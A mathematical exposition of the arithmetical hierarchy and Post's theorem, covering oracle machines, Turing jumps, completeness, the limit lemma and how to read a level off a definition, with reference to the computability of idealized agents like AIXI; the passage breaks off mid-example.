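# Post's theorem and how to read Σn and Πn classifications of idealized agents

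## What do Σn, Πn and an oracle machine mean?

Solomonoff prediction, AIXI and reflective oracles are idealized constructions that no computer program can carry out. Solomonoff prediction guesses the next symbol in a sequence by averaging the predictions of every program that could have printed the symbols so far, with more weight on shorter programs. AIXI is an agent that uses a similar weighted mixture of programs as its model of an unknown environment and, at each step, picks the action with the highest expected reward under that mixture. A reflective oracle lets agents reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. It answers questions about whether a machine's output probability is above or below a threshold, even if that machine uses the same oracle, and it may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold.

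Some uncomputable problems are much harder than others. One can confirm that a program halts on a given input by running it until it stops, but no such procedure confirms that it halts on every one of infinitely many inputs. The standard scale for such differences, the *arithmetical hierarchy*, sorts sets of natural numbers by how often "there is" and "for all" must alternate in a definition. Post's theorem, named after the logician Emil Post, states that a machine needs one more oracle for a halting problem with each further alternation.

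### Computable relations and the halting set

The hierarchy concerns only natural numbers, but a number can encode a string, a fraction, a finite list or a program. Miller's *Lecture notes in Computability Theory* (2008) uses the pairing ⟨x, y⟩ = 2ˣ(2y + 1) − 1, which matches every pair of numbers with its own number: ⟨0, 0⟩ = 0, ⟨1, 0⟩ = 1, ⟨0, 1⟩ = 2. Repeated pairing encodes longer lists. A program is a finite list of statements, so it too has a code number, and "program e" means the program whose code is e.

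A *computable relation* is a relation on numbers that a Turing machine (the usual mathematical model of a program with unlimited memory) decides, always halting with yes or no. One such relation will do most of the work:

Halt(e, x, s): program e, started on input x, halts within s steps.

We can decide whether program e halts on input x within s steps by running it for s steps and checking whether it has halted. Without the bound s, this method fails, because a program that has not halted yet may still halt later.

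A set is *computably enumerable*, or c.e., if a machine can list its members, in any order and perhaps without ever finishing. Older texts say "recursively enumerable", and some computer scientists prefer "recognizable". A set is c.e. exactly when some program halts on its members and on nothing else, and also exactly when it has the form {x : ∃y R(x, y)} for a computable relation R. These three descriptions are equivalent because each implies the next and the last implies the first. Given a machine that lists the set, a program can wait for x to appear and halt if it does. Given a program e that halts on exactly the members, let R(x, s) be Halt(e, x, s). Given R, a machine can work through all pairs (x, y) and print x whenever R(x, y) holds. Hadzilacos (2025), in *The arithmetic hierarchy*, calls y a certificate, meaning a finite piece of evidence for membership that a machine can check.

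A non-member of a c.e. set may have no certificate. If x has not appeared on the list after a million steps, it may appear later or never. If the complement is also c.e., we can run both lists side by side, and x must eventually appear on one of them. So a set is computable exactly when both it and its complement are c.e.

The standard example of a c.e. set that is not computable is the *halting set*

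K = {e : program e halts on input e}.

K is c.e., since one can run program e on its own code and wait for it to halt. If the complement of K were c.e. too, some program d would halt on exactly the numbers outside K. Then program d would halt on d if and only if d lies outside K. But by the definition of K, d lies outside K if and only if program d does not halt on d. This is a contradiction, so the complement of K is not c.e., and K is not computable. This proof is called the *diagonal argument* because it uses only the entries (e, e) in the table of programs against inputs. It follows that no program can decide the more familiar version of the problem, whether program e halts on input x, because such a program would decide K by taking x = e.

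### The levels

The higher levels put more quantifiers in front of a computable relation. A set A is Σn if there is a computable relation R with

x ∈ A ⇔ ∃y₁ ∀y₂ ∃y₃ … Qyₙ R(x, y₁, …, yₙ),

where the n quantifiers alternate and the first is ∃. The last one, Q, is then ∃ if n is odd and ∀ if n is even. A set is Πn if it has a definition of the same kind that starts with ∀. It is Δn if it is both Σn and Πn, which takes two definitions, one of each shape. With n = 0 there are no quantifiers, and all three classes are just the computable sets. Σ1 is the class of c.e. sets, and Δ1 is again the class of computable sets, by the argument with two lists. Many texts, Miller's among them, write Σ⁰n with a raised zero, to record that the quantifiers range over numbers rather than over functions.

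The n in Σn and Πn counts alternating blocks of quantifiers, not individual quantifiers. A definition with ∃y∃z followed by a computable relation is still Σ1, because a single quantifier over the code ⟨y, z⟩ can replace the two. Negating a definition swaps ∃ and ∀, and the negation of a computable relation is computable, so the complement of a Σn set is Πn and vice versa.

Three questions about a program e serve as examples throughout the subject.

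Does program e halt on input x? The definition is ∃s Halt(e, x, s), with one existential quantifier, so the question is Σ1.

The set of programs that halt on every input is usually called TOT, for "total". Program e is in TOT exactly when ∀x ∃s Halt(e, x, s), which is a Π2 definition. The two quantifiers do not merge, because the number of steps s may depend on x. A finite run cannot confirm that e is in TOT, because there are infinitely many inputs to try, nor can it refute this, because a refutation would have to show that e runs forever on some input.

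Does program e halt on only finitely many inputs? This holds if there is a bound b beyond which the program never halts:

∃b ∀x ∀s (x > b → ¬Halt(e, x, s)).

The two universal quantifiers merge into one, so the set, FIN, is Σ2. Even someone who knew the right b would have to check infinitely many cases.

A formula gives only an upper bound on a set's level, because a simpler formula might define the same set. Miller proves that TOT is exactly Π2 and FIN is exactly Σ2. The notion of completeness, explained below, makes "exactly" precise.

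The levels sit inside one another. A quantifier over a variable that the relation ignores changes nothing, so one may add such dummies freely. If ∃y R(x, y) defines a set, then so do ∃y ∀z R(x, y) and ∀z ∃y R(x, y), and every Σ1 set is therefore both Σ2 and Π2, which is to say Δ2. The same trick works at every level and for Πn sets. In the diagram each line stands for an inclusion, from left to right:

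```
         Σ1          Σ2          Σ3
        /  \        /  \        /  \
      Δ1    Δ2    Δ2    Δ3    Δ3    Δ4   ...
        \  /        \  /        \  /
         Π1          Π2          Π3
```

All these inclusions are strict. At the bottom the diagonal argument has already done the work, since K is Σ1 but not Π1. It takes another example to show that Δ2 holds more than Σ1 and Π1 put together, and Hadzilacos builds one by attaching a tag to each question. Let P contain ⟨e, 0⟩ for every e in K and ⟨e, 1⟩ for every e outside K. If P were c.e., a machine could list it, keep the entries with tag 1, and so list the complement of K, which is impossible. If the complement of P were c.e., the entries with tag 0 would again yield the complement of K. So P is neither Σ1 nor Π1. Yet ⟨e, b⟩ belongs to P exactly when

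∃s ∀t [(b = 0 and Halt(e, e, s)) or (b = 1 and not Halt(e, e, t))],

and here, because s and t occur in separate clauses, the order of the quantifiers makes no difference. One order makes P a Σ2 set and the other makes it Π2. Strictness further up follows the same pattern, with harder halting problems in the place of K, and these need a stronger kind of machine.

### Oracle machines and the jump

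An *oracle machine* is an ordinary program with one extra instruction. The toy programming language in Miller's notes has three kinds of statement: add one to a variable, subtract one, and jump to another line if one variable is no greater than another. The oracle version adds a fourth, which sets y to 1 if x belongs to a fixed set B and to 0 if it does not. *Turing degrees, The Arithmetical Hierarchy and Post’s Theorem* (Getachew, 2023) describes the same idea as a machine with a working tape and a second, read-only tape that records membership in B as an endless row of 0s and 1s.

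The definition puts no condition on B, which can be arbitrarily far from computable. Nobody proposes to build such a machine when B is uncomputable. The definition is useful for comparison, because it lets us ask what else would become computable if facts about B were available. Two features of oracle machines matter later. The program text does not depend on the oracle, so one numbered list of oracle programs works for every B. A run that halts takes finitely many steps, so it uses only finitely many facts about B.

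If a machine with oracle B decides membership in A, then A is *Turing reducible* to B, written A ≤T B. If a machine with oracle B halts on exactly the members of A, then A is *c.e. in B*. The set FIN of programs that halt on only finitely many inputs illustrates the difference. Hadzilacos's machine for FIN uses as its oracle the c.e. set of pairs (e, b) such that program e halts on some input greater than b. Given e, the machine queries the oracle for b = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts at the first "no". It eventually gets a "no" if program e halts on only finitely many inputs, and otherwise it runs forever. So FIN is c.e. in a c.e. set, although this procedure does not decide it.

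Oracle machines have a halting problem of their own. The *Turing jump* of a set A is

A′ = {e : oracle program e, with oracle A, halts on input e}.

The diagonal argument applies unchanged to A′. A machine with oracle A can list A′ by running programs. If it could also list the complement, some oracle program d would halt, with oracle A, on exactly the numbers outside A′, so d would halt on its own code exactly when it doesn't. So A′ is c.e. in A but not computable from A. In the other direction, A is computable from A′. To find out whether x is in A, a machine can write an oracle program that looks x up and halts exactly when x is in A, then check whether that program's code is in A′. The jump of any set is therefore strictly harder to compute than the set itself. For example, a machine with an oracle for the halting problem can decide whether ordinary programs halt, but not whether programs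 that use the oracle halt.

Starting from the empty set, whose oracle is no help at all, the jump gives 0′, which is the ordinary halting set K. A second jump gives 0″, the halting set for machines with oracle 0′. After n jumps one has 0⁽ⁿ⁾, with 0⁽⁰⁾ the empty set itself. Post's theorem, whose proof comes in the next section, lines these sets up with the quantifiers:

- the Σn+1 sets are exactly the sets that are c.e. in 0⁽ⁿ⁾;
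- the Δn+1 sets are exactly the sets that are computable from 0⁽ⁿ⁾.

The shift in the index is easy to get wrong. A machine with one halting oracle, 0′, decides the Δ2 sets, while a machine with no oracle decides only the Δ1 sets. Getachew's slides use Δn in the statement of the theorem but correctly use Δn+1 in the proof. Hadzilacos defines the levels by oracle machines and then derives the quantifier form, whereas Miller and Getachew start with quantifiers, as the definitions above do. By Post's theorem, the two definitions are equivalent.

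### Translations, hardness and completeness

Turing reducibility is too coarse to separate Σn from Πn. An oracle for K is just as good as an oracle for its complement, since a program can swap yes and no, and so each of the two sets is Turing reducible to the other although only K is c.e. A stricter comparison keeps them apart. A *computable translation*, or many-one reduction, of A into B is a computable function f, defined on every number, with

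x ∈ A ⇔ f(x) ∈ B.

A many-one reduction of A to B, written A ≤m B, is a computable function f such that x is in A exactly when f(x) is in B. Deciding A this way uses B only once, at the end, and returns its answer unchanged. This restriction preserves levels. If B is Σn, substituting f(x) for x in its definition gives a Σn definition of A, because the relation at the core stays computable and the quantifiers don't change. The same holds for Πn and Δn.

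A set B is *hard* for a level if every set of that level has a computable translation into B. B is *complete* for the level if it is hard for the level and also belongs to it. A completeness proof therefore bounds the difficulty of B from both sides, since membership gives an upper bound and hardness gives a lower one. K is complete for Σ1. To show that it is hard, let A be any c.e. set and let a be a program that halts on exactly the members of A. Translate x into the code f(x) of a program that ignores its own input and runs a on x. If x is in A, that program halts on every input, including its own code, and if x is not in A, it halts on none. So f(x) ∈ K if and only if x ∈ A.

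Since f(x) halts either everywhere or nowhere, the same translation also reduces every c.e. set to TOT. This makes TOT hard for Σ1, but hardness for a low level leaves open how much higher the set is. Miller uses a single translation to prove that TOT is complete for Π2 and FIN is complete for Σ2. It sends the members of any Π2 set to programs in TOT and the non-members to programs in FIN.

No set is complete for Δ2 in this sense, which Miller leaves as an exercise. Suppose that A were complete for Δ2, and let D be the set of all e such that program e halts on input e with an output outside A. By Post's theorem, A is computable from 0′. A machine with oracle 0′ can therefore decide D by checking whether program e halts on e, running it if so, and testing whether the output is in A. Hence D is Δ2, and some program p must translate D into A. When p runs on its own code, p is in D if and only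 if the output is in A, because p is a translation. But by the definition of D, p is in D if and only if the output is not in A, so no such A exists. A lower bound for a set in Δ2 therefore has to take some other form, such as a proof that the set is not Σ1 or not Π1.

### Who stated what, and when

Oracle machines first appear in section 4 of Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, received in May 1938 and published in 1939. In the passage that Getachew quotes, Turing declined to describe the oracle any further "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". Ambos-Spies and Fejer (2006), in *Degrees of Unsolvability*, point out that Turing's oracle was one fixed set rather than an arbitrary one. (Membership in it requires that a certain calculation succeed for every number n, so it is a ∀∃ condition, like TOT.) The hierarchy comes from Kleene's *Recursive predicates and quantifiers*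 (1943), which also contains the first formal definition of relative computability in print, using recursive functions rather than oracle machines. Andrzej Mostowski found the hierarchy independently; Ambos-Spies and Fejer date his paper to 1947, while other accounts give 1946. In his 1944 paper on c.e. sets, Post proved that every c.e. set translates into the halting set and introduced degrees of unsolvability, but described Turing reducibility only informally. In a 1948 abstract he assigned to every set a complete set above it, in effect the jump, and announced that for every n both Σn+1 and Πn+1 contain sets of higher degree than anything in Δn+1. He gave no proof beyond connecting the result with the sequence of iterated jumps. Kleene's 1952 textbook gave the first full definition of reducibility by oracle machines and the first published proof that every set has such a complete set above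 it. In 1954 Kleene and Post together showed that sets of equal difficulty have jumps of equal difficulty. Ambos-Spies and Fejer credit Post with the link between jumps and quantifiers, but he never published it.

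## Why does each quantifier alternation cost one more halting oracle?

Post's theorem has three parts. For every n ≥ 0:

1. A set is Σn+1 exactly when it is c.e. in 0⁽ⁿ⁾.
2. If n ≥ 1, then 0⁽ⁿ⁾ is complete for Σn.
3. A set is Δn+1 exactly when it is computable from 0⁽ⁿ⁾.

Chung (2014), in *An Introduction to Computability Theory*, notes that Kleene, in his 1952 textbook, credited the theorem to Post. Terwijn (2004), in *Syllabus Computability Theory*, words part 2 differently, saying that the Σn sets are exactly the sets with a computable translation into 0⁽ⁿ⁾. In this version, parts 2 and 3 differ only in how a machine may use 0⁽ⁿ⁾. A machine that may query it once and must return the answer unchanged can decide the Σn sets, while a machine that may query it freely can decide the Δn+1 sets. Terwijn claims part 2 for every n, but it fails for n = 0, because 0⁽⁰⁾ is empty and only the empty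 set translates into it, while Σ0 contains all computable sets.

The proof is by induction on n. For n = 0, the oracle is empty and adds no computing power, so parts 1 and 3 reduce to the facts that Σ1 sets are the c.e. sets and Δ1 sets are the computable ones. Part 2 for n = 1 is the completeness of the halting set K. Now suppose that 0⁽ⁿ⁾ is complete for Σn, for some n ≥ 1. We use this to prove part 1 for the same n, and then use part 1 to prove that 0⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ is complete at the next level.

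Passing from quantifiers to oracles uses only the hardness of 0⁽ⁿ⁾, and passing back uses only its membership in Σn.

### From quantifiers to oracles

Let A be a Σn+1 set. Its definition starts with ∃, and what follows is a Πn condition B:

x ∈ A ⇔ ∃y B(x, y).

A machine with oracle 0⁽ⁿ⁾ can decide B(x, y) with a single query. The negation of B is Σn, and 0⁽ⁿ⁾ is hard for Σn, so there is a computable function f such that B(x, y) fails exactly when f(⟨x, y⟩) is in 0⁽ⁿ⁾. The machine computes f(⟨x, y⟩) and queries the oracle, and B(x, y) holds exactly when the answer is "no". Given x, the machine tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts at the first "no". It halts on exactly the members of A, so A is c.e. in 0⁽ⁿ⁾.

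Take the question whether program e halts on all but finitely many inputs. The definition is

∃b ∀x ∃s (x > b → Halt(e, x, s)),

which is Σ3, so the theorem promises a search with oracle 0″. For each b, the machine writes an oracle program that looks for an input x > b on which e never halts. That program uses oracle 0′ to test one x after another, and it halts if it finds one. Whether it halts is a question about machines with oracle 0′, so 0″ answers it. A "no" means that e halts on every input beyond b, and the search is over. The machine itself does only the outermost search, for b, and leaves the two inner quantifiers to the oracle.

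### From oracles to quantifiers

Now let A be c.e. in 0⁽ⁿ⁾, and let e be an oracle program that halts on exactly the members of A. We need a Σn+1 definition of A, but a run of e depends on an oracle that cannot be used in a computable relation.

But a program that halts with oracle A makes only finitely many queries, so some finite initial piece of A determines the run. The program halts in the same way with any other oracle that begins with that piece. Terwijn calls this the *use principle*. So instead of consulting the oracle, we can guess its answers, run the program on the guesses, and check the guesses separately.

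A guess consists of two finite lists, u for the numbers that should get the answer "yes" and v for those that should get "no". Let Run(e, x, s, u, v) be the relation that program e, started on x, halts within s steps if it gets "yes" for every number in u and "no" for every number in v, and that it queries no other number. This relation is computable, since a machine can simulate s steps and read the answers off the lists. Miller writes the guess as one finite string of 0s and 1s instead of two lists, and observes that the check is even primitive recursive, which means that loops of a length fixed in advance suffice for it. With this relation,

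x ∈ A ⇔ ∃s ∃u ∃v [Run(e, x, s, u, v), and every number in u is in 0⁽ⁿ⁾, and no number in v is in 0⁽ⁿ⁾].

We now count quantifiers. Since 0⁽ⁿ⁾ is a Σn set, "this number is in 0⁽ⁿ⁾" is a Σn condition. "Every number on this list is in 0⁽ⁿ⁾" is also Σn. We can replace the separate witnesses for each number with one long witness that encodes them all, and the remaining "for each number on the list" merges with the universal quantifier that comes next. (If n = 1, there is no next quantifier, but a machine can check the finite list directly.) Similarly, "no number in v is in 0⁽ⁿ⁾" is a Πn condition.

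Both conditions are Σn+1, as we can see by adding a dummy quantifier. When we join two Σn+1 conditions with "and", we can put their leading ∃ quantifiers side by side, then their ∀ quantifiers, and so on, and merge each pair. The quantifiers over s, u and v merge with the leading ∃, so A is Σn+1 and part 1 holds for n.

### A run with three queries

Take n = 1, where the oracle is K, and let program d do the following on input x: query x, then x + 1, then x + 2, and so on, and halt at the first "no". Suppose that programs 5 and 6 halt on their own codes and program 7 does not. Started on 5, program d gets "yes" for 5, "yes" for 6 and "no" for 7, and halts after three queries. The correct guess is therefore u = {5, 6} and v = {7}, and the condition to check is

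∃t [Halt(5, 5, t) and Halt(6, 6, t)] and ∀r ¬Halt(7, 7, r).

A single number t works for both "yes" answers, because a program that halts within some number of steps also halts within any larger number. Moving the quantifiers to the front gives the whole statement the form ∃s ∃t ∀r, which is Σ2.

Program d also halts on wrong guesses, so the simulation alone cannot tell which guess is right.

| Guessed answers | Does d halt on this guess? | Are the "yes" answers true? | Is the "no" answer true? |
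|---|---|---|---|
| 5 no | yes | there are none | no, program 5 halts |
| 5 yes, 6 no | yes | yes | no, program 6 halts |
| 5 yes, 6 yes, 7 no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 yes, 6 yes, 7 yes, 8 no | yes | no, program 7 never halts | irrelevant |

A false "no" about program 6 fails because, for some r, program 6 halts within r steps. A false "yes" about program 7 fails because program 7 does not halt within t steps for any t. Each query depends on the answers before it, so only the true run passes both tests.

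The extra alternation comes from the "no" answers. If an oracle program looped forever whenever it got a "no", every halting run would contain only "yes" answers. The Πn condition would then drop out of the formula, and the set on which the program halts would be Σn, no higher than the oracle. With oracle K, for example, an ordinary machine could replace each query by running the program in question and waiting for it to halt. The oracle adds something only when it confirms that a program will never halt, because no finite run can confirm that. The number of "no" answers doesn't affect the level, since any finite number of Πn conditions can be combined into one.

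### The next jump

Part 2 for n + 1 now follows easily. Since 0⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ is the jump of 0⁽ⁿ⁾, it is c.e. in 0⁽ⁿ⁾ and therefore Σn+1 by part 1. For hardness, let A be any Σn+1 set. By part 1, some oracle program a, run with oracle 0⁽ⁿ⁾, halts on exactly the members of A. As in the proof that K is hard for Σ1, the translation sends x to the code of a program that runs a on x and ignores its own input, except that this program is now an oracle program. Computing the translation requires no oracle, since it only involves writing the program, not running it.

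Part 3 follows from part 1. A set is Δn+1 when it and its complement are both Σn+1, that is, when both are c.e. in 0⁽ⁿ⁾. By the argument with two lists, which works for any oracle, this is the case exactly when the set is computable from 0⁽ⁿ⁾. (In the proofs of two of the four parts into which Chung divides the theorem, the printed Σn should read Σn+1.)

### No two levels coincide

For every n ≥ 1, 0⁽ⁿ⁾ is Σn but not Πn. If it were also Πn, it would be Δn, and by part 3 it would be computable from 0⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. But 0⁽ⁿ⁾ is the jump of 0⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, and no set computes its own jump. It follows that the complement of 0⁽ⁿ⁾ is Πn but not Σn, and that Δn is a proper subset of both classes.

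Replacing K with 0⁽ⁿ⁾ in the tagged set that separated Δ2 from the levels below it gives a set that is neither Σn nor Πn, for the same reason as before. A machine with oracle 0⁽ⁿ⁾ decides this set, so it is Δn+1. Every inclusion in the diagram of the hierarchy is therefore strict.

Terwijn proves the same fact without oracles, by applying the diagonal argument to the quantifiers themselves. For the third level, let K₃ be the set of all e such that

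∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃s (program e halts on input (e, x₁, x₂) within s steps).

K₃ is Σ3. If its complement were also Σ3, the complement would have a definition ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ R(z, x₁, x₂, x₃) with R computable. Let d be a program that, on input (z, x₁, x₂), searches for an x₃ with R(z, x₁, x₂, x₃) and halts if it finds one. Taking z = d, the supposed definition puts d outside K₃ exactly when ∃x₁ ∀x₂ (program d halts on (d, x₁, x₂)). But this is also the condition for d to be in K₃, which is a contradiction, so the complement is not Σ3. The same construction gives a set Kn for every n, and Terwijn shows that each is complete for Σn. By Post's theorem 0⁽ⁿ⁾ is also complete for Σn, so Kn, which is built by adding quantifiers, and 0⁽ⁿ⁾, which is built by iterating the halting problem, are computably reducible to each other.

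Some sets lie above all the levels. Tarski proved that the set of codes of true sentences about the natural numbers with addition and multiplication is not Σn for any n, a result Terwijn sets as an exercise. For any set A in the hierarchy, a machine can take a number x and write down a sentence that is true exactly when x is in A, which gives a computable translation of A into the set of true sentences. If the set of true sentences were Σn for some n, every set in the hierarchy would therefore be Σn too, including 0⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, which is not Σn.

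### The limit lemma

For n = 1, part 3 describes the Δ2 sets as those that a machine can decide with oracle 0′. There is also a description that uses only ordinary machines. A set A is *limit computable* if there is a computable function g(x, s), with values 0 and 1, such that for every x the values g(x, 0), g(x, 1), g(x, 2), … change only finitely often and settle on 1 if x is in A and on 0 if it is not. The *limit lemma*, which Terwijn attributes to Joseph Shoenfield, is the statement that the following are equivalent:

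- A is Δ2;
- A is computable from 0′;
- A is limit computable.

By Post's theorem, the first two are equivalent. If A is limit computable, then the final value is 1 exactly when the guesses are 1 from some stage on, which has the form ∃s ∀t followed by a computable relation. The final value is also 1 exactly when the guesses are 1 at arbitrarily late stages, which has the form ∀s ∃t followed by a computable relation. So A is both Σ2 and Π2, which means it is Δ2.

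What remains is to get from the oracle to the guesses. Let program e decide A with oracle K, and let K_s be the finite set of programs with code below s that halt on their own code within s steps. An ordinary machine can compute K_s. Let g(x, s) be the output of program e on x after at most s steps with K_s as its oracle, or 0 if the program has not halted by then. With the true oracle K, program e halts on x after finitely many queries. From some stage on, K_s agrees with K on all the numbers queried, and s exceeds the length of the run, so g(x, s) is correct from then on. (In Miller's printed proof, the approximation takes the value 1 whenever the run halts. It should take the run's output.)

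Miller also gives a direct way to turn guesses into a decision with oracle 0′. For each s = 0, 1, 2, ..., the machine queries the oracle about whether a search for a change in the guesses after stage s would halt. When the oracle first answers "no", the guess at stage s is final. An ordinary machine can make the same guesses, but it cannot in general determine when they have stopped changing. For example, to guess membership in K, let g(e, s) be 1 if program e has halted on its own code within s steps and 0 otherwise. For each e, the guess changes at most once, but no computable function bounds the stage at which it changes, because such a bound would make K decidable.

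Miller shows how to get the guesses from just a definition of a Δ2 set and a definition of its complement. Any Π2 condition on x is equivalent to "R(s, x) holds for infinitely many s" for some computable relation R. If A is Δ2, both A and its complement are Π2, so there are computable relations P and Q such that P(s, x) holds for infinitely many s exactly when x is in A, and Q(s, x) holds for infinitely many s exactly when x is not. The guess at each stage is "in A" if P last held no earlier than Q did, and "not in A" otherwise. Only one of the two relations holds infinitely often, so the guesses are correct from some stage on.

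Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call a program that produces such guesses an *anytime algorithm*. One can stop it at any moment and take its current answer, which is right if the program has run long enough, but one does not know how long is enough. They require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable because, they argue, an ordinary machine cannot even approximate anything higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. The limit lemma makes this cut-off precise for sets. If a set is not Δ2, every computable sequence of guesses fails on at least one number, either by never settling or by settling on the wrong answer. The lemma's proof also works if all the machines have an additional oracle, so a limit can replace one oracle at higher levels too. For example, a set is Δ3 exactly when a machine with oracle 0′ can guess it in the limit.

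The approximation K_s has a trap in it. Terwijn's proof of Post's theorem uses it to express "program e halts with oracle K" by the formula

∃s ∀t > s (program e halts within t steps with oracle K_t).

This causes no error where Terwijn uses it, because the programs there decide a set and so halt on every input. It is wrong for programs that may run forever. Let q₀, q₁, q₂, … be programs that all halt on their own codes, but slowly, and consider an oracle program that queries them in turn and halts at the first "no". With oracle K, it gets "yes" every time and never halts. But suppose each qᵢ is still running when the oracle program reaches its query about the next one. Then at every late stage t, the oracle program can reach a query about some qᵢ that has not yet halted. It therefore gets a false "no" and halts with oracle K_t for every large t, so the formula wrongly counts it as halting.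 The proof of part 1 avoids this because it guesses the answers once and then requires the guesses to be true.

### Does a program halt on every input?

No finite run of an ordinary machine can confirm or refute that program e is in TOT, the Π2 set of programs that halt on every input. A machine with oracle 0′ can refute it by querying whether e halts on 0, then on 1, then on 2, and so on, stopping at the first "no". The machine stops at its 1001st query if e halts on every input except 1000, and never stops if e halts on every input. So the complement of TOT is c.e. in 0′, as part 1 requires of a Σ2 set.

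No machine with oracle 0′ can decide TOT, however cleverly it uses the oracle. Suppose one did. By the limit lemma, there would be a computable function g such that, as s grows, g(e, s) settles on 1 if program e is in TOT and on 0 if it is not. Kleene's recursion theorem, which Terwijn proves, lets us write a program that uses its own code. Let p be the program that, on input z, computes g(p, s) for s = z + 1, z + 2 and so on, and halts as soon as one of these values is 0.

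If p halts on every input, g(p, s) settles on 1. Then for a large enough z there is no later 0 to find, so p does not halt on z, a contradiction. If p fails to halt on some input, g(p, s) settles on 0. Then there is a 0 after every z, so p halts on every input, again a contradiction. So no such g exists, and 0′ does not decide TOT. If an ordinary machine makes a sequence of guesses about whether each program always halts, its guesses settle on the wrong answer, or never settle, for at least one program.

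One more jump is enough to decide whether e is in TOT. The searching machine above is a program with oracle 0′, so a single query to 0″ determines whether it ever halts. If it doesn't, e is in TOT. The complement of 0″ is Π2 and TOT is complete for Π2, so an oracle for TOT would also decide 0″. The two problems are therefore equally hard, and no weaker oracle would be enough.

### "Complete" and "hard" oracles

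Part 1 is often stated without mentioning 0⁽ⁿ⁾. In their paper on AIXI, Leike and Hutter write that a set is Σn if and only if it is recursively enumerable on a machine with an oracle for a Σn−1-complete set. Their companion paper on prediction, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), has almost the same sentence, with "hard" in place of "complete". Both papers define hardness by computable translations, as above.

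The version with "complete" is correct. Any two sets that are complete for the same level reduce to each other, so an oracle for either one can replace an oracle for the other.

If "complete" is weakened to "hard", only one direction of the statement still holds. A machine with a hard oracle can list every Σn set, because that direction of the proof uses only hardness. The other direction also needs the oracle to belong to its level, so that the guessed answers can be checked with few enough quantifiers. A hard set may lie outside the level, and it can be so strong that a machine using it as an oracle also lists sets that are not Σn.

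The failure already occurs at n = 1. Every set B other than the empty set and the set of all numbers is Σ0-hard, because we can reduce any computable set A to B by deciding whether x is in A, then outputting a fixed member of B if it is and a fixed non-member if it isn't. So the halting set K is Σ0-hard. But a machine with oracle K can list the complement of K, which is not Σ1.

For n = 2, any set B of numbers can be joined to the halting set 0′ by forming a new set that contains 2x for every x in 0′ and 2x + 1 for every x in B. Miller writes this join as 0′ ⊕ B. It is Σ1-hard because doubling reduces 0′ to it, and a machine can decide B by querying it on odd numbers. If B is the set of true sentences of arithmetic, a machine with this oracle can decide every set in the hierarchy. Since B was arbitrary, every set of numbers is c.e. in some Σ1-hard set, so reading the sentence as "some hard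 oracle" would make every set of numbers Σ2.

The sentence is true if "a hard set" means "every hard set", because the hard sets include the complete ones, and a set that is c.e. in a complete set is at most Σn+1. Chung's version, that a set is Σn+1 exactly when it is c.e. in some Σn set, is correct as stated. Requiring the oracle to be Σn keeps it from being too strong, and "some" lets us choose one that is strong enough. The word "hard" does not affect Leike and Hutter's results on Solomonoff's predictor, because their proofs use quantifiers and computable approximations, not the oracle form of the theorem.

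## How do you read a level off a definition, and when is that level exact?

The *Tarski–Kuratowski procedure*, named after Alfred Tarski and Kazimierz Kuratowski, turns a definition into a level of the hierarchy:

1. Write the definition with "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and quantifiers over numbers.
2. Unfold every word that hides a quantifier, until only computable relations remain.
3. Move all the quantifiers to the front, renaming variables where two quantifiers share one.
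4. Merge neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind.
5. Absorb bounded quantifiers, such as "for all x < b", into the computable relation.
6. Count the alternations. With k alternations, the set is Σk+1 if the first quantifier is ∃ and Πk+1 if it is ∀. If no quantifiers are left, the set is computable.

Hofstra (2007) points out in *Recursion Theory* that the first step, finding a suitable definition, is not mechanical and takes mathematical insight. Some sets, such as the set of true sentences of arithmetic, have no such definition. The second step is easy to get wrong because ordinary words can contain unstated quantifiers. "Halts" contains "there is a number of steps", "infinitely many" contains "for every bound there is a number beyond it", and "decidable" contains "there is a program".

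### Why the rules are valid

A quantifier can move out past "and" or "or" because the other part of the formula does not mention its variable. Since a negation swaps ∃ and ∀, and "if A then B" means "not A, or B", quantifiers in B keep their kind and quantifiers in A change it:

(∃s P(s)) → Q ⇔ ∀s (P(s) → Q).

"If and only if" stands for two implications. Each side is the hypothesis of one and the conclusion of the other, so when the quantifiers are moved to the front, each one appears once as ∃ and once as ∀. Adjacent quantifiers of the same kind are then merged with the pairing code, as before.

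A bounded quantifier directly in front of a computable relation costs nothing, since a machine can check the finitely many cases in a loop. If an unbounded quantifier stands in between, we first have to swap the two. Two quantifiers of the same kind swap freely. For opposite kinds, Simpson (2009), in *Computability, Unsolvability, Randomness*, uses the equivalence

(∀x < b) ∃z P(x, z) ⇔ ∃w (∀x < b) (∃z < w) P(x, z).

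If the left side holds, we can pick one witness z for each of the b values of x and take w to be any number larger than all of them. The other direction is immediate. The rule fails without the bound b. For example, every x has a larger z, but no w is larger than every x. Negating both sides gives the matching rule for (∃x < b) ∀z. Repeating these swaps moves every bounded quantifier inwards until it reaches the computable relation.

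The bound has to be computable from the variables that come before it. Let b(e) be one more than the number of steps that program e runs on its own code, or 0 if it runs forever. Then e is in the halting set K exactly when (∃s < b(e)) Halt(e, e, s). This definition has only a bounded quantifier, but K is not computable, because no machine can compute b(e) to determine when the loop over s should end.

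### Two definitions worked to the end

"Programs e and f halt on the same inputs" unfolds to

∀x [(∃s Halt(e, x, s) → ∃t Halt(f, x, t)) and (∃u Halt(f, x, u) → ∃v Halt(e, x, v))].

The quantifiers over s and u stand in hypotheses, so they become universal when they move out. If we move them first, we get

∀x ∀s ∀u ∃t ∃v [(Halt(e, x, s) → Halt(f, x, t)) and (Halt(f, x, u) → Halt(e, x, v))].

After merging, the prefix is ∀∃, so the set of such pairs ⟨e, f⟩ is Π2. If we had moved t and v out before s and u, the prefix would have been ∀∃∀, which is also correct but only shows that the set is Π3. When there is a choice, it is better to start with the quantifiers that merge with the one already in front.

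The second example is "the set of inputs on which program e halts is decidable". This set is c.e. in any case, so it is decidable exactly when its complement is c.e. too, which means that some program f halts on exactly the inputs on which e does not:

∃f ∀x (exactly one of e and f halts on x).

Since programs are numbers, "there is a program" is an ordinary number quantifier. "Exactly one" means "not both, and at least one". "Not both" unfolds to ∀s ∀t ¬(Halt(e, x, s) and Halt(f, x, t)), and "at least one" to ∃u (Halt(e, x, u) or Halt(f, x, u)). Moving everything to the front gives

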